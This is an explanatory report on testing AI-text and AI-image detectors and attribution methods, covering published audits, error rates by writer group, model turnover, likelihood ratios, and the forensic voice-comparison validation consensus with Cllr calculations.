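Radvand and colleagues proved that upper limits on both error rates fall exponentially as the text gets longer. If an error rate is 10% at 100 tokens and falls this way, it will be about 1% at 200 tokens and 0.1% at 300. The limits fall more slowly when the sources are more alike. When two listed models are very similar, halving the difference between them roughly quadruples the text needed for the proof to guarantee the same error rate.

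The guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- Every token has a probability of either zero or at least some fixed minimum.
- The other source differs enough from A. If that source is unknown, its divergence from A must exceed A's own expected surprise.
- The examiner can compute the probability that A gives to each token.
- The examiner knows the prompt.

Assuming a minimum probability is harmless, since computers round very small numbers anyway. The other assumptions often fail. A lightly fine-tuned copy of A may hardly diverge from it, and no length of text can distinguish an exact copy from A. Some developers of closed models don't reveal token probabilities, and the person who wrote the prompt for a disputed essay usually doesn't want to share it. Edited text is also no longer purely A's output.

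In experiments with four open models and 300-token texts, the test that compares listed models wrongly named the suspected model at most 2% of the time, but missed up to 14% of its texts. Radvand and colleagues then calculated surprise with a small stand-in model, so the test needed less access to the suspected model. It caught 82.5% of AI texts at a 5% false positive rate, or 48.6% after synonyms replaced some of the words. This experiment compared AI texts with human ones, so the 82.5% and 5% rates give a likelihood ratio of about 16 for AI over human authorship, but no ratio for the suspected model over another model.

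### When a generator can reproduce a real image

*Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) argues that an image's content alone can't reveal its origin if a generator can reproduce the image exactly. For instance, a generator may have memorised a photograph from its training data. If it outputs the same pixels, a detector that uses only pixels must produce the same result for the photograph and the copy.

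This is right for exact copies, but a generator that can produce an image may still be very unlikely to do so. If it would produce a particular holiday photograph once in a trillion tries, it is a poor explanation for that photograph, unless someone deliberately tried to reproduce it.

Hashmi and colleagues also tested twenty detectors on images from ten generators released between December 2022 and May 2026. The accuracy of the best detector available at each point fell from 99.5% on the 2022 generators to 76% on the 2026 ones. Most of the others were close to 50% on the newest generators, which is about chance, so someone who had to choose a detector without knowing the generator would probably do worse than 76%.

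Hashmi and colleagues propose a method that certifies real images instead of flagging fakes. For each generator on a list, it works backwards from the image to an input that might produce it, runs the generator on that input and compares the result with the original. The method certifies the image as authentic *relative to that list* if no generator comes close, and otherwise abstains. They set the thresholds so that at most 1% of generated images would receive a certificate.

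In a test of this method on 3,000 images from Reddit, 1,116 (37%) passed against a generator from 2022, but only 55 to 79 (about 2% to 3%) passed against generators from 2024. About 1% of generated images would also pass, so if all 3,000 were real photographs, the likelihood ratio for a certificate has fallen from about 37 to between 1.8 and 2.6. The method also needs the generators' weights, so it can't rule out a generator whose developer keeps them private.

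### Texts with more than one author

A text may also have more than one author. Mikros expects forensic linguists to face increasingly complex chains of human and machine authorship. A student might draft an essay, have a chatbot rewrite it and then edit the result. Attributing the essay to the chatbot alone or the student alone would be misleading.

Desai and colleagues asked models to judge a text's ideas and its prose separately. They defined ideas as what the author decided to say, including the claims, events and organisation, and prose as the words used to say it. The table gives Claude Fable 5.2's verdicts on a sample of 860 documents.

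| Who produced the document | Prose judged AI | Ideas judged AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, human prose | 0% | 0% |
| AI ideas, human prose | 0% | 98.0% |
| AI ideas, AI prose | 96.5% | 89.2% |
| Human ideas, AI prose | 81.2% | 0.7% |

A verdict of "AI prose" is excellent evidence that a person did not write every word, but it barely distinguishes text that AI generated from a person's text that AI reworded, with a likelihood ratio of only 96.5/81.2, or about 1.2. A verdict of "AI ideas" gives a ratio of about 127 for the same comparison, although that figure rests on a handful of errors at most. A prize jury that accepts AI polishing should therefore test whether the ideas came from AI.

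Not every model is good at recognising AI ideas that people have put into their own words. Google's Gemini 4 Argon recognised only 30% of them. Content can also mislead a detector. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes treated a date in a text as proof that the text predated AI. When it did so for human texts that AI had reworded, its accuracy on prose fell from 80% to 35%.

Two models can also contribute to the same text, as when one paraphrases the other's answer. Naming only one of them would then be incomplete. *Who's Behind the Text?* leaves it to future research to determine which source contributed each part.

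### Did DeepSeek-R1 learn from OpenAI's models?

In March 2025, researchers at Copyleaks, a company that sells AI detection, reported that their classifier had attributed most texts by DeepSeek-R1 to OpenAI. Tech.co's headline was that DeepSeek "could be training on OpenAI's output". Its article gave the share as 74.2% and repeated the company's false positive rate of 0.04%.

Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025), in *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three classifiers on texts from the Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI model families. They accepted a verdict only when all three classifiers agreed. The 0.04% figure comes from a test on 200,000 texts from the same families, which did not include DeepSeek. They then gave 13,000 prompts to four models that the classifiers had not been trained on.

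| True source | Assigned to OpenAI | No agreement | Likelihood ratio for OpenAI against this source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 98.6% | 1.3% | |
| Claude, Gemini and Llama | 0.05% | 1.0% | About 1,900 |
| Phi-4 | At most 0.7% | 99.3% | At least 140 |
| Grok-1 | 0% | 100% | Very high |
| Mixtral | 26% | 65% | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.2% | 25.7% | 1.3 |

An "OpenAI" verdict is almost worthless for identifying who wrote a text if DeepSeek-R1 could have written it. OpenAI's models wrote none of the texts in the bottom row, so the 74.2% labeled "OpenAI" are all false positives.

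The press was interested in how DeepSeek had trained the model. That calls for a different comparison, one that shows how often a model would resemble OpenAI's this closely if its developer had not trained it on OpenAI's outputs. Three comparison models are too few to estimate that rate. Mixtral and Grok-1 also came out about a year before R1, when the web probably had less ChatGPT text for a model to learn from.

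How the researchers collected the texts may also matter. They ran Phi-4 and Grok-1 on their own machines and got almost no agreement. They used a commercial service for Mixtral and DeepSeek-R1, the two models whose texts often produced agreement. Settings or formatting that varied between the two setups could therefore explain part of the difference in agreement.

Several explanations besides deliberate copying could produce the resemblance:

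- DeepSeek's training data may have included web pages that people wrote with ChatGPT.
- It may have included public collections of GPT answers. One of the four sources of test prompts, alpaca-gpt4, is a collection of this kind.
- The two companies may have trained on similar web text or rewarded a similar style of answer. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, note that independently developed models can give similar responses.
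- With no category for DeepSeek, the classifiers may have settled on the nearest family they knew. The results for Phi-4 and Grok-1 show that they don't always do this.

*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) adds that DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, said it was called ChatGPT when asked which model it was. That answer would be consistent with deliberate copying, but a model could also learn it from ChatGPT conversations posted online. Bitton and colleagues were more careful than the headline and wrote only that the resemblance "raises questions regarding its causes".

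A better test would use many models with known training histories, including some whose developers definitely did not train them on OpenAI's outputs. Such models may be hard to find. Desai and colleagues cite Elon Musk's testimony that his company xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, so Grok 4.7, which resembles GPT, may not count as an independent model.

Investigators can also test the suspected model directly. SetPrint sends two models the same questions, then sends versions with misspellings and compares how each model's answers change. In a test with 13 source models and 149 possible descendants, it identified 40% of the real descendants at a 1% false positive rate, a likelihood ratio of about 40. Those descendants were fine-tuned, compressed or differently configured versions of the source models. These results may not hold for a model that learned only from another model's answers,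 the kind the headline suggested DeepSeek had built.

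## Test material that matches the case, and how to count errors

Workado advertised its AI text detector as "98 percent" accurate. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that this figure was false, misleading or unsubstantiated. Independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the detector's model was trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers submitted marketing copy.

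An FTC director said that the product "did no better than a coin toss", but whether that is fair depends on how many human texts the detector also flagged, which neither the press release nor the analysis reports. The analysis describes the 53% as accuracy on AI-generated text, which may mean that the detector caught 53% of AI texts. If so, and if it also flagged 50% of human texts, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1 and the comparison to a coin toss is fair. If it flagged only 1% of human texts, the ratio is 53, and a flag would be useful evidence even though the detector missed nearly half of the AI texts.

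The FTC finalized its order against Workado later in 2025 by a 3–0 vote. The company may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence that is "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness". The order does not specify what test would meet that standard. Workado must keep its evidence, describe it online within a day of making a claim, and email eligible customers about the settlement. It must also report on its compliance after one year and then annually for three more years. The order covers detectors for text, images and video and generally lasts 20 years, and each violation may cost up to $53,088.

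### Designing a test around the disputed item

Suppose a university suspects that model M wrote a 400-word essay submitted by a student whose first language is not English. A relevant test needs essays of about that length on similar questions. M should write some of them. Comparable students, rival models and models closely related to M should write the rest, because any of these could have written the essay if M did not. If the student used a grammar checker, the tester should run the test essays through one too.

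A detector that works well on one kind of writing may fail on another. In *Different Time, Different Language* (2026), Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický trained detectors on Czech news, fiction and non-fiction. A simple detector based on word frequencies wrongly flagged 1.0% of human texts from the same collection, but 80.2% of thesis abstracts that students had written before ChatGPT. A more powerful detector, built on a language model, wrongly flagged 0.3% of the human texts from the collection and 66.2% of the abstracts.

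A test can also be too easy if the human and AI texts differ in some irrelevant way. The second Czech detector classified 71.6% of essays by native-speaking schoolchildren correctly, but the files contained non-breaking spaces, an invisible character that keeps two words on the same line. After the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, accuracy fell to 42.4%. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) guarded against this problem when training detectors on scientific abstracts. A database had simplified the typography of the human abstracts, so the researchers converted the quotation marks and dashes in the AI versions to the same plain forms.

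The tester has to know that people wrote the human texts without AI, which is difficult for anything recent. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on published abstracts. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013–15, but Pangram flagged 14.9% of the 336 from 2023–25 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Nobody can tell how many of the later flags are errors, because the scholars may have used AI. Older texts avoid this problem, although they may not resemble what people write today. Essays that students write under supervision would be better test material, but they take more effort to collect.

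The tester should also keep related texts together when dividing material between training and testing, as Modarres and colleagues did with answers to the same prompt. Essays by the same student should stay together too, because a classifier that sees some of them in training can learn that student's habits and look more accurate in testing than it would be on work by other students.

Scoring should be blind, meaning that whoever prepares the texts and records the verdicts does not know where each text came from. Even routine preparation can change a verdict. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) removed headers, essay questions and stray formatting from the applications they studied. This changed the detector's label for 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of them from AI to not AI. Someone who knew the right answers could unintentionally clean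 the texts until the results improved.

Finally, the tester should fix the threshold before seeing test results. Nakajima and Mizuno set theirs on abstracts from a pool of 30,925 papers that no detector had trained on, aiming for a 1% false positive rate. A detector trained on text from all the models together flagged 0.8% of a separate set of human abstracts, also held back from training, so the threshold worked about as intended.

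### The Chicago audit

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, the best-known independent audit of commercial detectors, University of Chicago economists Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested Pangram, GPTZero, OriginalityAI and an older open-source detector based on the language model RoBERTa. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, drawn from news, blogs, novels, résumés, and reviews of products and restaurants. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a matching passage for every human one.

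One proposal is to compare detectors using a *policy cap*, the highest false positive rate an institution will tolerate. The institution sets each detector's threshold to stay within the cap, then compares how much AI text each one misses. The cap makes the comparison fair, because a score of 0.8 may mean something quite different from one detector to another.

| Detector | Human texts flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | AI texts missed, cap of 0.5% | AI texts missed, cap of 1% |
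|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.05–0.3% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The ranges cover the four models. GPTZero fell from 100% to under 3% because it gave about 14 human passages scores as high as those of most AI texts. Fourteen errors among 1,992 passages fit under a 1% cap but not a 0.5% cap, so meeting the lower cap meant flagging almost nothing.

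Pangram's results are impressive, but some of the audit's figures overstate the accuracy of all the detectors. Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using the same passages on which they measured the headline error rates. Pangram's threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. They wanted to show each detector at its best, but a university with one disputed essay can't choose a threshold this way because it doesn't know whether the essay is AI-generated. The results at a fixed threshold of 0.5 are a better guide. At that threshold, Pangram still flagged no human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI ones.

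The audit also tried a cap of 1 in 10,000, but 1,992 passages are too few to test it. Pangram flagged one human passage at that setting, and one error in 1,992 is about five times the cap.

The choice of texts matters too. Half the passages were excerpts from novels, which were among the easiest to classify, and none were student essays. Some of the AI texts may also have been unrealistically easy. In one published example of a short AI passage, Claude Sonnet 4 declines to make a joke about people with dwarfism, a response few readers would mistake for a human blog post.

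### What later audits confirm

Later tests support the finding that Pangram rarely flags human writing. It flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts in Nakajima and Mizuno's study. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), it flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period when AI text should have been rare. An open-source detector flagged 1,593 of the same pages, but Pangram found no AI writing in any of them, so nearly all of those flags were probably errors.

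Pangram missed much more AI text in the later tests. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models reduce human-written abstracts to their key points and then rewrite the abstracts from those points. Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta and the newest in the study. In the web study, it missed 29% of the AI text that was not in English.

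Much of the difference from the Chicago results probably comes from how much of the text the AI contributed. Karr and colleagues varied this using Gemini 3 Flash. When the model wrote a new abstract from the article alone, Pangram missed about 3%. When it only refined the existing abstract, Pangram missed 36% of the older abstracts and 20% of the recent ones. The Chicago models wrote each passage from scratch, which is easier to detect.

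Testers have to settle the exact claim before they count errors, because it determines whether a flag on a refined abstract is an error. Pangram flagged 64% of the older refined abstracts. These flags are correct detections if the claim is that AI changed the wording, but false positives if the claim is that the scholar did not write the abstract. Karr and colleagues report the same flags under both descriptions.

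Two detectors that do well on benchmarks can disagree about real documents. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 200 human texts. But in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero was run on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled as AI, and it labelled 108 of them as human. Given Pangram's record on human text, GPTZero probably missed AI writing in most of the 108. Even so, for any of those 108 articles, an editor could have cleared or accused the reporter by choosing which detector to use.

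### Errors by group of writers

In the 2023 study of non-native writers that Mikros describes, seven detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by Chinese students and 5.1% of 88 essays by US schoolchildren. Al Ali and colleagues ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same essays. It flagged 23.1% of the Chinese students' essays and none of the US schoolchildren's. This is a large improvement, but the false positive rate for the Chinese students is still far too high for disciplinary use.

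Plagramme's scores on these essays had almost no correlation with how predictable their words were, so predictability can't explain its errors. The usual explanation for the 2023 result was that learners of English choose predictable words, as language models do. In Czech, learners' texts were less predictable than those of native speakers, probably because the grammar gives learners more chances to make mistakes. None of the three detectors tested was consistently biased against learners of Czech. So a test on learners of one language is weak evidence about learners of another.

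For American admissions essays, the evidence is more reassuring. Isley and colleagues found that, among applications from before ChatGPT was available, Pangram wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.3% of applicants, and GPTZero did so for 0.8%, counting only its high-confidence AI verdicts. They found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. But with so few errors to compare, the study could have missed a modest difference between groups.

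*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) isolated the effect of polished English by comparing manuscripts by non-native speakers with versions corrected by human editors. Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three researchers, supplied 135,389 pairs. On the originals from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 open detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. The author and the content had not changed, so these two detectors were responding partly to the quality of the English. A tester who wants to know how often a detector falsely flags students who hired a proofreader needs to include proofread essays in the test.

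Some groups are harder to study because nobody has labelled their writing. After autistic writers reported false accusations, *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from autism forums and general ones. A 2019 detector built for GPT-2 flagged 1.9% of the autism forum posts and 1.5% of the general ones. With every post cut to 300 words, so that length could not explain the gap, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is small, some of the posts may have been AI-generated, and forum membership is only a rough guide to who is autistic. Newer detectors would also need their own test.

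Differences between academic fields can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a detector look biased when it may not be. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the recent chemistry abstracts in Karr's study and 26.6% of the recent theology abstracts, but none of the 74 older theology abstracts. That last result would be unlikely if Pangram's false positive rate in theology were above 4%. Most of the recent theology flags therefore probably reflect AI use, unless theologians' style has changed a great deal in ten years.

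### When a new model appears

An error rate can go out of date on the day a developer releases a new model. To measure this effect, Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors only on a company's earlier models and tested them on the next one. For 18 of 20 releases, the detectors still caught more than 85% of the rewrites. But they caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, although the equivalent detector for the preceding Meta release had caught 99.2%. The age of a test is therefore a poor guide to whether it still holds, since one release may change little and the next may ruin it. (New generators have also defeated most image detectors.)

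An updated detector can miss text from older models. Detectors trained on output from the three latest OpenAI models caught at most 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-4. If a disputed essay dates from 2024, the examiner has to test the current detector on text from 2024 models as well.

A simple comparison of word frequencies can give early warning that a detector may fail on a new model. Nakajima and Mizuno compared how often each pair of models used each word, on a scale from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for no words in common. The more two models differed, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other, with a rank correlation of −0.85. The two releases that defeated the detectors were also the two whose vocabulary differed most from that of earlier models by the same company. A tester could therefore sample each new model's output and prioritize retesting the detector when the vocabulary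 has shifted a lot.

An attribution method also needs testing on rival models' text as well as human writing. In the same experiment, a detector trained to separate GPT-4o's rewrites from human abstracts also flagged 99.5% of Llama 3.3's rewrites, so its flags could not support a claim that GPT-4o in particular wrote a text.

Test results also apply to only one version of the detector. On September 30, 2026, shortly after Nakajima and Mizuno finished their tests, Pangram retired the version they had used. Anyone who cites their 1 in 5,000 figure for a later version is assuming that the update did not make the detector worse.

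### A court tool that could not reach a verdict

Maura Grossman, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo who also teaches law, co-directs a Canadian project to build a free tool that helps courts recognise AI-generated evidence. The tool uses several leading algorithms, which examine an item and vote on it. Grossman told The Canadian Press (*Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is ‘challenging’*, 2026) that the tool had seemed more effective in the laboratory than in real life. In the two real situations where she tried it, the algorithms disagreed too much to be helpful.

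Courts rarely see the original file, which may have disappeared by the time a lawsuit begins, perhaps three years later. Social media sites compress a picture and often strip its metadata, and emailing it can alter it further. A laboratory can reproduce some of these changes by posting its test pictures online, downloading them and forwarding them several times before running the detectors.

Two attempts are too few to measure how often the tool fails to reach a verdict. But if it failed in only 20% of real cases, it would fail twice in a row just 4% of the time, so its failure rate is probably higher than 20%, unless Grossman happened to try it on unusually hard cases. Failing to decide is much better than accusing the wrong person, but a tester should report how often it happens, as with the "inconclusive" answers of firearms examiners.

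Counting a text as AI-generated whenever any one of several detectors flags it leads to more false accusations than using a single detector. Nakajima and Mizuno combined 23 detectors in this way, each with a false positive rate of about 1%, and the combination flagged 11.9% of human-written abstracts. If the detectors' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 21%, so the detectors shared some of their mistakes. Agreement among several detectors is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

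### How many clean tests are enough

A detector that makes no errors in a test may still have a false positive rate above zero. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of getting through $n$ independent tests without an error is $(1-p)^n$. Testers usually report the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

In the watermark study by Tamim and Khan, two of the detectors flagged none of 237 unmarked texts. Their false positive rates could still be as high as about 1.3%, since any higher rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests if there are no errors, 4,700 if there is one, and 6,300 if there are two.

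| Test | Items not from the source | Wrongly flagged | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
| Two watermark detectors, Tamim and Khan | 237 | 0 | 1.3% |
| Pangram, Karr and colleagues | 306 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Pangram, Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 | 0 | 0.15% |
| Pangram, Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 | 1 | 0.09% |
| Pangram, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 | 2 | 0.03% |

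These limits account only for chance in drawing the sample. They apply to texts like those tested, so a test of 20,100 web pages does not establish a rate of 0.03% for student essays. Each group of writers also needs its own count. If a test of 3,000 essays includes only 100 by second-language writers and produces no errors, the limit is 0.1% overall but 3% for those writers.

### Why versions of one text are not separate tests

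The formula assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Suppose a tester needs 3,000 human essays but has only 100, and makes 30 lightly edited versions of each. If the detector mistakes one student's plain, orderly style for M's, it will probably flag most of the 30 versions, and if it accepts the original, it will probably accept the versions too. The tester therefore learns little more from the 3,000 versions than from the 100 original essays.

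Statisticians estimate the loss with a correlation, $\rho$, which is 0 if versions of the same text are no more alike in their results than unrelated texts and 1 if they always give the same result. For $k$ texts with $m$ versions each, the test is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent tests. With 100 essays in 30 versions and a correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 results are worth about 440, and a test with no errors would allow a false positive rate of about 0.7% instead of 0.1%. If the correlation is 1, they are worth only 100, and the limit is 3%.

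The same problem arises when one student contributes several essays, or when many AI texts answer one prompt. The simplest remedy is to use one text per author, as Chambers and Kelley did with their Reddit posts. Another is to keep all the texts but treat each group of related texts as a unit. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 rewrites of each of 400 papers, or 9,200 in all. To estimate the uncertainty in Pangram's miss rate for each field, they repeatedly drew random samples of papers, keeping each paper's 23 rewrites together.

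Testers should also count errors in the unit the accusation concerns, such as applicants rather than essays. In the study by Isley and colleagues, each applicant submitted five essays. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of essays and its errors are independent, an admissions office that rejects anyone with even one flagged essay would turn away about 0.5% of honest applicants, five times the error rate per essay.

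## Likelihood ratios and how voice comparison validates them

An error rate describes all the items that a method flags, so it treats a text that barely passed the threshold the same as one that far exceeded it. An examiner can instead calculate a likelihood ratio for a single item from that item's own score. Specialists in forensic voice comparison, who assess whether two recordings are of the same speaker, have agreed on how to test whether such ratios are reliable.

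### From a score to a likelihood ratio

Suppose a classifier scores texts for how much they look like model M's work, and a disputed text scores 7. The number means nothing by itself. To interpret it, an examiner runs the classifier on texts known to be by M and on texts from the relevant population . In this invented example, M's texts score 6 on average and the others score 2, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The likelihood ratio is the height of M's curve at 7 divided by the height of the other curve:

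$$\text{LR} = \frac{e^{-(7-6)^2/8}}{e^{-(7-2)^2/8}} = e^{3} \approx 20.$$

A score of 7 is therefore about 20 times as likely for a text by M as for a text from another source. A detector with a threshold of 4 would flag both a text that scores 4.5 and one that scores 9, but their likelihood ratios are 1.6 and 148.

When the two curves have the same spread, the conversion is a straight line. If $s$ is the score, $\mu_M$ and $\mu_O$ are the average scores for M and the other sources, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, then

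$$\ln \text{LR} = a s + b, \qquad a = \frac{\mu_M - \mu_O}{\sigma^2}, \qquad b = -\frac{a(\mu_M + \mu_O)}{2}.$$

Here that gives $\ln \text{LR} = s - 4$. In *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this method on synthetic speech alongside kernel density estimation, which draws a smooth curve through the observed scores. Kernel density estimation is more flexible and can fit scores that don't follow a bell curve, but it doesn't guarantee that a higher score produces a higher ratio.

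This conversion is a form of calibration, and it needs texts that the classifier did not train on. A classifier usually separates its training texts better than new ones, so ratios based on the training texts would be too extreme. The examiner then needs a third set of texts to test the ratios.

If the calibration has worked, a ratio of 20 occurs 20 times as often for texts by M as for texts from the relevant population. Classifier probabilities often fail this test. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of texts by M and by others outputs a 95% probability that M wrote a text. That implies a ratio of 19, but an overconfident classifier might output 95% only five times as often for M's texts as for the others.

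The formula also gives ratios for scores that nobody has tested. A score of 14 would give a ratio of about 22,000, although a set of 200 texts by M would probably contain none that scored that high. The ratio depends entirely on the assumption that the bell curves keep their shape far from the data.

### Why similarity is not enough

A score has to reflect typicality, or how common the shared features are in the relevant population, as well as similarity.

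Suppose an examiner's score measures only how similar a text is to M's average text. Of M's texts, 60% score above 0.9, compared with 6% of texts from other sources, so a score above 0.9 gives a ratio of 10. But these high-scoring texts include both bland ones that most chatbots could have written and distinctive ones with M's rare habits. The figures are again invented:

| Texts scoring above 0.9 | Share of M's texts | Share of other sources' texts | Likelihood ratio |
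|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | 30% | 5.9% | 5 |
| Distinctive | 30% | 0.1% | 300 |
| All | 60% | 6% | 10 |

The examiner would report a ratio of 10 for either kind of text. That overstates the evidence against M by a factor of 2 for a bland text and understates it by a factor of 30 for a distinctive one. Better calibration can't fix this because the score no longer contains the information that distinguishes the two.

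*Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) specifies that the scores to be calibrated should account for both similarity and typicality. The corrected camera score that Loison and colleagues used comes closer to this because it accounts for how well a photograph matches other phones.

An examiner also has to choose which false pairings to use. Reinders, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Source‐anchored, trace‐anchored, and general match score‐based likelihood ratios*, distinguish three approaches to linking a photograph to a camera. For AI text, a source-anchored ratio would compare M with texts from other sources, a trace-anchored ratio would compare the disputed text with other models, and a general ratio would use mismatched pairs of any models and texts. General pairs are easy to collect, but most involve unrelated models. If M has close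 relatives, these pairs will make a false match look rarer than it is.

### What the 2021 consensus recommends

The consensus on voice comparison has 13 authors and seven supporters, including staff of forensic laboratories, academic researchers and a lawyer from a Dutch prosecutor's office. It covers systems that produce numerical likelihood ratios for use in court. It does not cover investigative uses or other branches of forensic science, though Morrison and colleagues hoped that it would interest people in those branches. Their procedure runs as follows:

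1. State the two competing propositions, including the relevant population, and explain them to the court.
2. Describe the conditions of both recordings, such as their length, background noise, speaking style and compression.
3. Find calibration and validation recordings that represent the population and reflect those conditions.
4. Run the system on pairs from the same speaker and pairs from different speakers, without giving it the answers.
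5. Report the results as a log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr) and a Tippett plot, and check both for miscalibration.
6. Compare the disputed recording with the suspect's, and check whether the resulting ratio is within the range that the validation produced.

The third step requires test pairs that reproduce the conditions of the case, so a collection of noisy recordings is not enough. If the disputed recording is a telephone call and the suspect's is a police interview, each test pair should consist of a call and an interview. Similarly, if a student may have edited a disputed essay and the examiner has unedited samples from M, the test should compare edited essays with unedited samples.

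The speakers used to validate the system must also be different from those used to train or calibrate it. If there are too few speakers for separate sets, the examiner can use cross-validation. When testing a recording of speaker A against one of speaker B, the examiner recalibrates the system without any comparison involving A or B. For AI text, the equivalent would be to leave rival model R out of calibration when testing whether the method mistakes R's texts for M's. This would show what happens when the true source is a model the examiner never sampled. The number of models matters as well as the number of texts, since 10,000 texts by eight models allow only 28 pairs of models.

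Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether the test data are similar enough to the case is a subjective judgement, which the examiner should explain to the court. They argue that bias is less of a danger when people make such judgements early and leave the final comparison to the system. An examiner may use an existing validation report if its conditions are close enough to those of the case. Otherwise, the examiner has to run a new validation.

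Under the consensus, an examiner should not compare the recordings if they cannot find or produce a suitable validation, or if their system turns out to be miscalibrated.

### Calculating Cllr

Cllr penalises each likelihood ratio according to how little it supports the true answer, or how strongly it supports the wrong one. If there are $N_s$ same-source pairs with ratios $\text{LR}_i$ and $N_d$ different-source pairs with ratios $\text{LR}_j$, then

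$$C_{\text{llr}} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i=1}^{N_s}\log_2\left(1+\frac{1}{\text{LR}_i}\right) + \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{j=1}^{N_d}\log_2\left(1+\text{LR}_j\right)\right].$$

The two kinds of pair count equally, even if the test contains many more of one than the other. The table shows the calculation for a test with three pairs of each kind, then repeats it with every ratio ten times too high.

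| True answer | Ratio | Penalty | Ratio × 10 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 100 | 0.014 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Same source | 10 | 0.138 | 100 | 0.014 |
| Same source | 0.5 | 1.585 | 5 | 0.263 |
| Different sources | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.1 | 0.138 |
| Different sources | 0.2 | 0.263 | 2 | 1.585 |
| Different sources | 4 | 2.322 | 40 | 5.358 |
| **Cllr** | | **0.72** | | **1.23** |

In the first version, the average penalty is 0.579 for same-source pairs and 0.866 for different-source pairs, so Cllr is 0.72. The two misleading ratios, 0.5 and 4, account for 90% of the total. One confident mistake can outweigh several good results: if the 4 had been 4,000, Cllr would have risen to 2.33.

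The second version ranks the six pairs in the same order, so any measure based only on ranking would score both versions the same. Cllr rises to 1.23 because the ratios now overstate the evidence for a common source.

A Tippett plot shows this kind of error. Its horizontal axis is the likelihood ratio, usually on a logarithmic scale. One curve shows the share of same-source pairs with a ratio at or below each value, and the other shows the share of different-source pairs with a ratio at or above it. The heights of the curves at a ratio of 1 give the shares of misleading results. In the first version, a third of the pairs of each kind have misleading ratios. In the second, both curves have shifted to the right, and the misleading share is zero for same-source pairs and two thirds for different-source pairs.

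Ratios can also be too far from 1, which makes the curves too shallow, or too close to 1, which makes them too steep. An examiner can often correct either problem by recalibrating. In Morrison and colleagues' example with artificial data, calibration reduced one system's Cllr from 1.068 to 0.698.

### Why the only threshold is 1

A system that always returned a likelihood ratio of 1 would give a court no information. Each result would incur a penalty of $\log_2 2 = 1$, so its Cllr would be exactly 1. A system with a Cllr below 1 provides some useful information on average, but a court would be better off without a system whose Cllr is above 1. Morrison and colleagues therefore call 1 the "only logically justified" threshold.

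They reject a stricter limit because weak evidence can add up. Three independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 4 each have a combined ratio of 64, and a court that dismissed each one as weak would lose all of it. Difficult conditions, such as short recordings with background noise, should move a well-calibrated system's ratios towards 1. The ratios then already reflect how weak the evidence is, so there is no need to exclude it.

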